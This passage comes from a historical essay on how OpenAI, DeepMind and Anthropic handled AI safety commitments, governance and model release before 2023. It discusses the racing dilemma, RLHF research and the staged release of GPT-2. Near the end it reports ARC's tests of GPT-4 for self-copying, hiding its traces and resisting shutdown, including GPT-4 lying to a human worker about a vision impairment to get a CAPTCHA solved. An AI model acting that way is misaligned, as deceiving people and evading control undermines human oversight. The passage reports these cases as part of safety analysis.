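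Only OpenAI could invoke the clause, in practice through its board. A competitor that met the conditions had no right to demand help, and nobody outside OpenAI could force it to decide whether a competitor had met them. OpenAI would also need to know how close the other laboratory was to building AGI, and a laboratory that was about to succeed would have good reasons to keep that secret. Companies could also disagree about who counted as value-aligned, so two companies could each promise to help the other and still keep competing because each thought the other was careless.

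OpenAI never invoked the clause before 2023. No developer was publicly known to be within two years of AGI, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI would have broken its promise. The clause applied only when another developer was close to AGI, and it didn't restrict how hard OpenAI could compete before then.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, controlled by the original nonprofit, in which investors could earn a limited return. Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times the investment a year earlier, according to a message to Musk from Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between. The final cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

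OpenAI's cap on investor returns was deliberately set so high that it would matter only if the company became extraordinarily valuable, since very few investments return a hundred times their cost. If AGI produced most of the world's wealth, the cap would prevent a few investors from owning that wealth. But it did little to reduce the pressure to sell products in the years before AGI, because an investor who had earned five times the original stake could still hope for far more.

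Control by the nonprofit was more important for safety. The nonprofit's board governed the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors agreed that the company's duty to the Charter came before its duty to make them money. On paper, the board could dismiss the chief executive or refuse to release a system, even if this destroyed the company's value.

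The board did not publicly use these powers against the management until November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, note that concerns about AI safety were among the explanations, although the board had publicly accused Altman only of not being consistently candid. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not make the decision last, because the company depended, as it had before 2023, on its employees and on Microsoft, its largest investor.

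OpenAI gave up the cap in a 2025 restructuring that turned the for-profit part into a public benefit corporation, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The nonprofit kept control. The cap was supposed to matter once OpenAI became enormously valuable, and the company was already valuable when it dropped the cap.

Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman in his lawsuit of having "stole[n] a charity". Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026) reports that a nine-person jury unanimously found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, which left open whether OpenAI's founding promises were legally binding.

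The time limit for claims of breach of a charitable trust was three years, so the verdict implies that Musk knew or should have known the grounds for his complaint by about 2021. The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors. Musk said he would appeal. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can also enforce a charity's purposes, but neither took OpenAI to court over its structure before 2023.

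### Anthropic's reasons in 2021

According to KTVU's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic. The best known were Dario Amodei, who had spoken at the 2016 workshop in Pittsburgh, and his sister Daniela. When Dario's departure became public in December 2020, OpenAI wrote that he and several colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research.

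Anthropic introduced itself in May 2021 by announcing that it had raised $124 million. Amodei said the goal was to make the research advances needed to build more capable, general and reliable AI systems, and then to deploy those systems in a way that benefited people. The company planned to study how large models work and how to steer them with human feedback. The announcement did not mention a quarrel with OpenAI, human extinction or loss of control.

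In March 2022 the Amodeis told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that Anthropic's founders had wanted a small, close team that would make one concentrated bet on large models and their safety. In later accounts, the founders said more about their distrust of OpenAI's leadership and the dangers of AGI. Those accounts may well be accurate, since people often leave a job for reasons they don't announce. But they are weaker evidence of what mattered most in 2020, because the founders gave them after the risk had become a respectable subject and Anthropic had become OpenAI's direct competitor.

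Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start. In Delaware, where it registered, directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its founding document. The law protects directors who turn down a profitable but dangerous product, but does not require them to do so. Members of the public cannot sue directors for getting the balance wrong, and shareholders can only if their stake is large enough.

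Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that its first investment documents had provided for a committee with no financial stake in the company to choose some of its directors. The committee, which later became the Long-Term Benefit Trust, was due to choose its first director in 2023. Until then, the founders and investors governed the company much as they would any other start-up.

### What people undertook in joint statements

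Developers also signed statements alongside their competitors and critics, including the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI research in January 2015 and its Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. Between those dates, the largest American technology companies set up the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit for research and discussion.

| Statement | Who supported it | What they undertook |
|---|---|---|
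| Open letter, January 2015 | Thousands of people, including DeepMind's founders, Musk and Facebook's head of AI research, Yann LeCun | Recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, without promising to do any |
| Partnership on AI, September 2016 | Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft; Apple and OpenAI joined in 2017 | To pay for the organisation, share good practice and follow a set of general tenets |
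| Asilomar principles, January 2017 | Over a thousand AI and robotics researchers, and many others | Endorsed 23 principles, with no procedure for applying them |
| California resolution, August 2018 | Both houses of the state legislature | Expressed support for the Asilomar principles, with no legal effect |

The open letter attracted many people because its central demand was modest. It said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which a sceptic about AGI could accept as easily as Bostrom, though an attached paper on research priorities discussed the possibility of losing control of superintelligent machines. The letter also led Musk to give the Future of Life Institute $10 million that month, and the institute awarded the first grants, to 37 research projects, in July.

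The Partnership on AI listed safety among its subjects, but its members mainly meant the safety of AI in hospitals, cars and similar settings. Its tenets included keeping AI research robust, reliable and secure, but a company could claim to be doing this already, and nobody had the job of checking. Brockman, a competitor, told Musk in 2018 that Hassabis had created the organisation "to steal OpenAI's thunder", though Brockman also thought the Partnership's director would bring OpenAI credibility as a board member.

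The Asilomar principles address advanced AI risk directly. The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the conference participants who considered it agreed. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Others call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and for avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The last of these is incompatible with ruling out superintelligence for the next twenty years, which Obama's advisers had come close to doing three months earlier.

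People signed the Asilomar principles as individuals, so a senior Google researcher's signature did not commit Google. The principles also leave their hardest terms undefined. A signatory could speed up development and still claim to be avoiding a race, because nobody had agreed on what counted as cutting corners on safety. California's resolution mentions existential risk only by repeating the principles, and legislators could vote for it as a respectable statement on AI ethics without having a view on AGI.

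### Ng, LeCun and Zuckerberg

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He wanted a government body to study the technology and then regulate it, before something went wrong. A week later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in an online broadcast that people who promoted doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible".

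Zuckerberg's main argument against delay was that AI could save lives by diagnosing diseases and preventing car accidents, so he thought that anyone who argued against it was arguing against saving those lives. This is a good objection to slowing all AI research, but a weaker one to Musk's proposal, because a regulator could study AGI without delaying software that looks for skin cancer. In remarks that a journalist sent to Musk's office in 2016, Zuckerberg had also called an AI catastrophe far-fetched and much less likely than disasters from disease or violence. He thought machines would always serve people "unless we really mess something up", which is what alignment researchers expected to happen.

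Andrew Ng, a member of the 2008–09 AAAI panel who later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He saw no clear path from existing systems to machines that surpassed people, and thought the alarm distracted from job losses, which were already coming. His comparison works only if people would have time to respond once the problem appeared, as they would with overpopulation, which develops over generations. Good and Yudkowsky had argued that AI might improve itself too fast for that.

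LeCun, who had signed the open letter, said in 2017 that no AI system was close to the general intelligence of a rat. He also argued that people associate intelligence with a desire for power because humans, as social animals that compete for status, evolved to have both. He saw no reason for engineers to build that desire into a machine.

In an online debate in 2019, Stuart Russell replied to LeCun with Omohundro's point about self-preservation. He argued that even a robot that only fetches coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, though it has no survival instinct. LeCun answered that designers could add safeguards to the objective and correct a robot that behaved badly, and that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it such a crude goal.

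LeCun was probably right about coffee robots, because engineers could observe and repair them. His answer is weaker for the systems Yudkowsky feared, which would behave well until they could prevent repairs. His answer also assumes that designers choose a system's goals directly, as they did in Russell's example but do not when they train a large language model. The limits of that assumption were less obvious in 2017, when the best-known AI systems played board games.

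All three dissenters had a professional interest in public confidence in AI. Musk had interests too, since he ran a car company developing self-driving software and had co-founded a laboratory trying to build AGI.

### The argument for building AGI first

Altman's email of May 2015 contains most of the argument for building AGI despite believing that it could destroy humanity. The argument starts from the premise that nobody can stop AGI from being built. Katja Grace disputed this premise in December 2022, arguing that societies do give up valuable technologies. The premise is also partly self-fulfilling, because a company founded on the belief that AGI is inevitable makes AGI harder to avoid.

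The argument also works only if it matters a great deal who builds AGI first. It would matter if the first AGI quickly became more powerful than everything else. If progress is gradual and many systems have similar abilities, the developer that comes second or third may have nearly as much influence. Brockman told *Wired* in 2016 that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep a bad one in check, which, if true, meant there was less reason to hurry.

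The argument also assumes that the new developer will be more careful than the one it overtakes. OpenAI's founders worried about Hassabis, even though he had been thinking about safety for years and wanted a single cautious team. Two of them then worried about Musk, and later a group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. Several of these people believed they were more trustworthy than someone else who was also trying to build AGI safely. They can't all have been right, and an outsider had little basis for choosing between them.

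The argument also assumes that a careful developer can stay careful while it competes. OpenAI's history is at least partial evidence against this. It began as a nonprofit, and its founders wrote in 2015 that having no obligation to earn money would let them focus on benefiting humanity. It later raised billions from investors because it could not otherwise afford the computers it needed.

The most serious objection is that each new competitor makes the others hurry. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's caution.

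Suppose a careless team has a capability of 0.5 and a caution of 0.5, for a score of 0. If it wins, the chance of disaster is 50%. A careful team with a capability of 0.7 can beat it only by choosing a caution below 0.7, which means accepting a risk of slightly more than 30%. So far, the lower risk supports the case for building first. But if the careless team responds by cutting its caution to 0.3, its score rises to 0.2. The careful team must then choose a caution below 0.5 to win, and the risk rises above 50% even though the more responsible team is ahead.

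Armstrong and his colleagues found that disaster can become more likely when more teams compete or when teams know how much progress the others have made. The danger falls when skill matters more than risk-taking, since a team with a large lead can afford to be careful. The model omits much, including regulation and the possibility that one team's safety research helps another. It still shows why the Charter's promise was sensible, because a team that stops competing and helps the leader removes some of the competitive pressure.

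OpenAI's emails show this hurry. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's researchers enormous counteroffers, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wanted to give OpenAI "a high sense of urgency" because he thought DeepMind was more likely to succeed with each year. In 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned Musk that a lab too small to compete with Google could be "making things worse" by publishing research that Google could copy.

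Defenders of building first could reply that Google would have pushed ahead regardless, and that a laboratory with its own advanced models can study how those models fail, hire people who care about safety, and give governments a source of advice other than Google. Anthropic has made similar arguments since 2023. These benefits are real, but weighing them against the harm from a faster race requires a reliable estimate of how quickly AI would have advanced without OpenAI or Anthropic, and nobody has one.

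On 1 October 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or another company did. In the email, which came out in the Musk case and which Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He did not mention safety in the passage. Fewer competitors might have slowed the race, as Hassabis had hoped a single team would, but Altman's plan would also have put a capable model into more people's hands sooner. OpenAI did not release the model that year.

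## What AI developers did about safety and release

Before 2023, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all did some research on how to make AI safe or took some care over which models they released. Fear of a catastrophe from advanced AI was seldom their only reason, because the same work often improved their products or made misuse harder.

### Five problems that needed no superintelligence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the cleaning-robot paper that the White House quoted that year, described five ways in which a system might cause accidents. Three of its six authors worked at Google and one at OpenAI.

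| Problem | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The goal covers one task, so the system has no reason to avoid damaging anything else |
| Reward hacking | The system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task |
| Scalable oversight | The designers can recognise good behaviour, but checking it is too expensive to do often |
| Safe exploration | While learning, the system tries something that does serious or irreversible harm |
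| Distributional shift | The system meets conditions unlike its training and makes bad decisions, perhaps without any sign of trouble |

Simple remedies for these problems tend to fail. Designers could penalise a robot for every change to its surroundings, but it would then also resist changes made by people. They could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but suddenly doing nothing is dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Limiting the robot's influence is also difficult. One standard measure counts how many different outcomes an agent can bring about, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes scores very low because the robot can only press it or not. A robot penalised for having influence might also smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

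"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, is mainly about accidents with ordinary AI systems. It cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but Amodei and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and could make it too speculative. The paper still touches on advanced AI risk, because they expected the five problems it describes to become more important as AI grew more capable.

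DeepMind researchers turned several of the problems into small computer games in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent could see one score, while the researchers kept a hidden score for what they actually wanted. Agents trained with two standard methods learned to earn the visible score but failed where the two scores differed. The researchers had expected this, because neither method had a way to handle the difference. One game tested whether an agent would let people interrupt it, a problem that Bostrom had raised with the White House and that was not among the five. Another tested whether an agent behaved differently when its supervisor was absent. Both games tested very simple versions of the behaviour that Yudkowsky feared.

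### Teaching a machine by comparing clips

It is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg properly, but easy to see whether it has. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this difference to train agents without a formula. The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, although the two companies were competing for researchers. Their method repeats three steps:

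1. The agent acts, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips one or two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and chooses the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict such choices, and the agent trains to earn the reward it predicts.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. If two clips have totals of A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^A / (e^A + e^B). Equal totals give 50%, while totals of 2 and 1 give about 73%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people have made.

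On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with about 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true score. The Atari video games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, agents learned most of them to some degree but never got past the first level of one game. The researchers also used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, without a written formula for a backflip. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers estimated that training on an Atari game would cost about $36 in human labour at the American minimum wage and about $25 in computing.

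The method could fail when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing *Pong*, a simple tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies, because the reward model had captured only part of what people wanted. Another weakness was that people could learn very little from clips of an agent acting at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) addressed this by having the agent imitate human players before it learned from comparisons.

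Christiano and colleagues gave advanced AI risk as one of their reasons for developing the method. They cited Bostrom and Russell on the danger of machines whose objectives differ from people's values, and wrote that communicating real goals to machines would be a significant step towards addressing that danger. They also wrote that the method could greatly expand what reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) can do. Both reasons applied equally when OpenAI started using the method on language models.

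### InstructGPT and the double purpose of safety research

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to continue text rather than do what a user asks, so it might respond to a question with a list of similar questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called this training objective "misaligned" and set out to correct it.

OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and it trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked answers from the models, and OpenAI used their rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model further on another 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its answers.

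The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When a task required the model to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. It also answered some questions as if their false premises were true. For example, it gave several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

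The last stage of training used 60 petaflop/s-days (a measure of total calculation), while the original training of GPT-3 used 3,640. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was at that point a cheaper way to help OpenAI's customers than training larger models.

OpenAI's alignment team ran the project, and most of the prompts came from people trying out OpenAI's models. The researchers saw no conflict between safety and commercial value. They argued that companies might not adopt alignment if it made AI systems worse at other tasks, an effect they called the "alignment tax". A safety method that also improves the product avoids this problem. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* likewise reported that basic safety research significantly benefited commercial usefulness.

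The argument is sound for existing products, but more useful models also bring in more money and more competitors, which leaves less time to solve the harder parts of alignment. Ouyang and colleagues admitted that they were not directly facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Contractors can rank two summaries of a short article, but they may approve a bad plan from a system that understands the subject better than they do.

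The results also depended on whose intentions the model followed. OpenAI staff wrote the contractors' instructions, and the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. InstructGPT usually did what its user asked, even if that was harmful. When researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that models that follow instructions better are also easier to misuse.

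### Why OpenAI held back GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company gave misuse as its reason and did not list loss of control. It thought people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk.

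OpenAI was also thinking about later models. It quoted a line from its Charter predicting that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less in future, and called GPT-2 a possible early case. It described the release decision as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Researchers in biotechnology and computer security had long debated when to withhold dangerous results, and OpenAI wanted AI researchers to start having the same debate. It also urged governments to measure AI's capabilities and spread more systematically. Clark, who was among those credited with the GPT-2 announcement, proposed this in detail with Whittlestone two years later.

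Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, including a senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane calls Cameron. Cameron remembered testing GPT-2 in an airport by generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. The results alarmed colleagues. Cameron said that OpenAI withheld the model because of possible misuse and also as "a symbolic thing". He thought that if researchers didn't change their publishing habits while it seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important. He and his colleagues had also noticed that Google was working on similar text generators, and they wanted to shape the discussion before Google published.

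Shevlane did his interviews between 2019 and 2021, so Cameron may have remembered the decision as more far-sighted than it was. But Cameron's account fits what OpenAI published at the time. Shevlane also explained that publishing habits would matter for AGI because AI researchers normally put their code and models online so that others can check their work. If they continued to do this, they would release the first machines more intelligent than people as a matter of routine.

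Concerns about misuse and loss of control could also lead to different priorities. In 2016 Ian Goodfellow, who wrote OpenAI's submission to the White House that year, called malicious use by people the most important issue in AI safety. He considered it "dangerously limited" to think only about keeping a superintelligent system's goals in line with ours, because people have different goals and some will build AI to do harm. GPT-2 fitted his concern much better than Yudkowsky's, because people could use it to write false stories but it had no plans of its own.

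### The four stages and the evidence of misuse

In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, under which it would publish larger versions of GPT-2 one at a time and watch how people used them.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | Published the smallest version |
| May | 345 million | Published this version and shared the two larger ones with selected partners |
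| August | 774 million | Published this version while partners continued their research |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published the full model |

OpenAI published the second version of GPT-2 partly because it thought many others could already train something similar. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* described its partners' research. A University of Oregon team was examining the model's biases, and a University of Texas at Austin team was studying whether software could detect its writing. OpenAI said their findings, or signs of malicious use, might still change its plan to publish the full model. According to MIT Technology Review, the company's report that month recommended staged release and research partnerships for future models.

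When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the full model scored 6.91, slightly above the 6.72 of the version already available. OpenAI's detection software caught about 95% of the full model's text, which was not accurate enough for a website checking millions of genuine posts to rely on it alone.

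The apparent lack of misuse has several possible explanations. The critics may have been right that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Propagandists may have had cheaper ways of writing propaganda, or OpenAI's monitoring may have missed them. Delaying the release can't have prevented much misuse for long, because other researchers were already copying the model.

### What the critics said

François Chollet, an AI engineer, was among those who called OpenAI's decision to withhold the model irresponsible, fear-mongering publicity, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, said that withholding it would hurt students and researchers with few resources, while malicious groups could rebuild it from OpenAI's paper. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI replied that the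 company was being cautious because it was not highly confident that good uses would outweigh bad ones.

Some language researchers were also annoyed that journalists had been able to try the large model before they could. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* quotes one of them, Matt Gardner, who accused OpenAI of deliberately creating the fuss. A few days earlier, Clark had said that part of the aim was to start a conversation about who should assess such risks and how. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, was more sympathetic. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he set out a case for release but said he was not ready to claim he knew the answer.

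Hugh Zhang, a language researcher at Stanford, made a fuller case for publishing in *OpenAI*, an article in The Gradient. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as edited photographs. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but knowing about Photoshop makes people doubt suspicious pictures, so he thought the best defence against fake text was to let everyone see how easy it was to make. He accepted that a short delay might sometimes be sensible and suggested that OpenAI commit to a date for the full release.

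The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argues against release on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Zhang's distinction is useful, but it weighs against open publication if a model can help build weapons or act by itself, because public awareness would offer little protection. Zhang agreed that nobody should make sufficiently dangerous destructive technology easily accessible.

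Staged release also relied on voluntary cooperation from people outside OpenAI. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation about Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how Connor Leahy, then a student, announced that he had copied the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others, partly because he came to agree that researchers needed a habit of caution. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. If a few people with borrowed computers could undo the policy, it would not have stopped a well-funded competitor.

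The GPT-2 release experiment had some value as practice for more dangerous models, even if GPT-2 itself was harmless, because it made researchers argue about release before much depended on the answer. But a warning about a model that turns out to be fairly harmless also makes the next warning easier to ignore.

### Restricting access to GPT-3

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and did not publish the model files. From June 2020, outside developers could send the model text and receive its replies over the internet through an API. For most of the next year and a half, people had to join a waiting list for access. The list began with OpenAI employees, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that this biased the eventual group of users towards the company's own networks.

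In 2020 OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing the model. Selling access would pay for its research, including safety work. Most organisations could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond if somebody misused it. The third reason is a real advantage, because nobody can take back a published model. It would matter more for a model with dangerous abilities of its own, though an API might not contain a system that could escape from the company's computers. OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to keep GPT-3 private. In September 2020 it licensed the underlying model to Microsoft, while other customers could use only the API.

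After about two years of watching how customers used its models, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. It had worried about political disinformation, but found people using the models to promote dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies. This supports the company's argument that it learned things from releasing models that it could not have learned in a laboratory. Such feedback is less helpful for catastrophic risks, because developers may not be able to correct course after the first serious case.

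### The 2022 principles and open releases

On 2 June 2022 OpenAI published joint recommendations with Cohere and AI21 Labs, two smaller companies that sold access to language models. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) described them as preliminary. The companies recommended that developers ban harmful uses and enforce the ban, test models for harmful behaviour, document known weaknesses, and work with people from varied backgrounds. Cohere, OpenAI, and AI21 Labs' *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment* (2022) also called for good working conditions for people who review model output, including the right to opt out of a given task.

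The joint principles covered misuse and accidental harm. They did not limit how capable a model could be or call for tests of whether a model could resist control. They were weak commitments because each company judged its own compliance. They also reflected how the three companies did business. AI21 Labs' *Best practices for deploying language models* says the principles came from experience with APIs, though the companies hoped they would be useful for other kinds of release too.

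Other developers made their models far more widely available that year. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy helped found, published a language model with 20 billion parameters in February. Its members argued that people outside the large companies needed access to such models to study their safety. In May, Facebook's parent company Meta published several smaller language models and offered researchers one as large as GPT-3. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, published the similarly large BLOOM in July. BLOOM's licence banned a list of harmful uses, an approach that researchers from Microsoft, Google and IBM had been developing since 2019. Such a licence provides grounds for legal action but is unlikely to deter someone intent on fraud.

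In August 2022 the British company Stability AI planned a staged release of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. It first let people use the model on the company's computers. The model files leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which concludes that staged release needs protection against leaks. By the end of 2022, a company could still restrict its own best model, but it could not stop other people from getting the general technology.

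### Who did the safety work

Several of the people behind OpenAI's early safety work later left. Of the seven people credited with the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark went on to Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI in late 2020 or early 2021, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Christiano left at about the same time to work on the theory of alignment at his Alignment Research Center (ARC). Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper with Christiano while at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI and became a leader of its alignment team.

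These moves spread safety research over more organisations and did not obviously reduce it. OpenAI lost experienced people but published the InstructGPT paper about a year later, by which time two of the paper's 20 authors had left the company.

On 24 August 2022, Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu published OpenAI's plan, *Our Approach to Alignment Research*. They wrote that unaligned AGI could pose substantial risks to humanity, and explicitly gave this as the reason for the work. They proposed to train AI with human feedback, then train AI to help people judge work that is too difficult for them to check. For example, an assistant might point out errors in a long summary of a book so that a person who had not read the book could grade it. Eventually, they planned to have AI do alignment research itself.

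The OpenAI researchers expected this to work because evaluating research is often easier than doing it, and a system might be useful for alignment research before it was dangerous. They acknowledged that models good enough to help might be as hard to align as AGI itself, and that the hardest part of the problem might have little to do with training signals. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that people could not safely rely on a powerful system's output if they could not check it. Christiano was more hopeful that weaker systems would help. The plan was a serious response to advanced AI risk, but it did not include a point at which OpenAI would stop building more capable models if alignment research fell behind.

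Team sizes would indicate how much effort each company put into such work, but they are hard to compare. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI, wrote in March 2023 that its scalable alignment team, which worked on supervising systems more capable than people, had about seven members. OpenAI then employed several hundred people. His figure leaves out those who worked on misuse, policy or other kinds of safety. A wider definition might include most of the 20 people who wrote the InstructGPT paper, although some of them were mainly improving a product. Safety staff are even harder to count at Anthropic, which presented much of its work on large models as safety research. At DeepMind, researchers on long-term safety worked alongside others who studied bias and reliability, so a total for "safety" would include both groups.

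### Testing GPT-4 and releasing ChatGPT

OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a much more capable successor to GPT-3, in August 2022. That month it began recruiting outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour in the model, and more than 50 took part. Among other things, they tested whether GPT-4 would help people make weapons, break into computers or spread disinformation. The public learned about this work on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released the model with a long document on its risks.

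ARC, Christiano's new organisation, tested early versions for a danger much closer to loss of control. Its researchers wanted to know whether GPT-4 could make money, copy itself to new computers and protect itself from being shut down. They put the model in a program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. The separate tasks included:

- tricking a particular person into giving away a password
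- setting up a language model on a new server
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring people online for simple jobs

In the best-known test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), GPT-4 needed a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and it falsely replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC's researchers had set up the task and helped the model carry it out. Overall, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gaining resources.

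ARC's testing was one of the clearest cases before 2023 of a developer letting outsiders check a model for advanced AI risk, but it was limited. ARC could not give the model extra training for these tasks, which might have improved the model's results, and did not test the final version. Christiano had worked at OpenAI for years, so he knew the subject well but was not a complete outsider. OpenAI had not announced which results would lead it to delay or cancel the release.

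While this work on GPT-4 continued, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. ChatGPT was built on a weaker model that had finished training early in 2022, and OpenAI trained it in much the same way as InstructGPT. The company called the release a research preview that would help it learn the system's strengths and weaknesses, and warned that ChatGPT might give wrong answers or follow harmful instructions. The announcement didn't discuss loss of control.

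OpenAI's decisions to release ChatGPT and to hold back GPT-4 for about seven months were more consistent than they look. Customers could already use similar models through OpenAI's API, so adding a chat window introduced few new dangerous abilities, whereas GPT-4 was a larger step. But a company that looks only at what a model can do may miss how its release affects other companies. ChatGPT was free and easy to use, reached a million users within five days, and made competitors hurry to release their own systems.

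Competition seems to have influenced the timing of ChatGPT's release. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had decided in mid-November to release a chatbot quickly, partly because they feared that rivals would do so first. This is consistent with Altman's email of 1 October about releasing a model before Stability AI. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. If so, the board, which was supposed to put the mission before profit, did not discuss the release in advance.

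Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up a race among competitors. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicizing the launch less would reduce that risk. OpenAI published this prediction in the document that accompanied the launch.

Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but did not release it that year. The company later said that it had chosen to use the model for safety research first, partly because it worried about setting off a race among AI developers. The release of ChatGPT started that race anyway, and Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

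## How attention compared with urgency, and why they differed

Governments and AI developers paid more attention to advanced AI risk in 2022 than in 2013, but the forecasts of researchers who worried about it had also become more alarming. The table compares attention with forecasts over four periods. Few alignment researchers published a probability between 2017 and 2019, so the row for those years uses an estimate by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. He put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at 1% to 10%.

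| Period | Probability of catastrophe | Timing of advanced AI | What researchers asked for | Strongest attention from governments | Strongest attention from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
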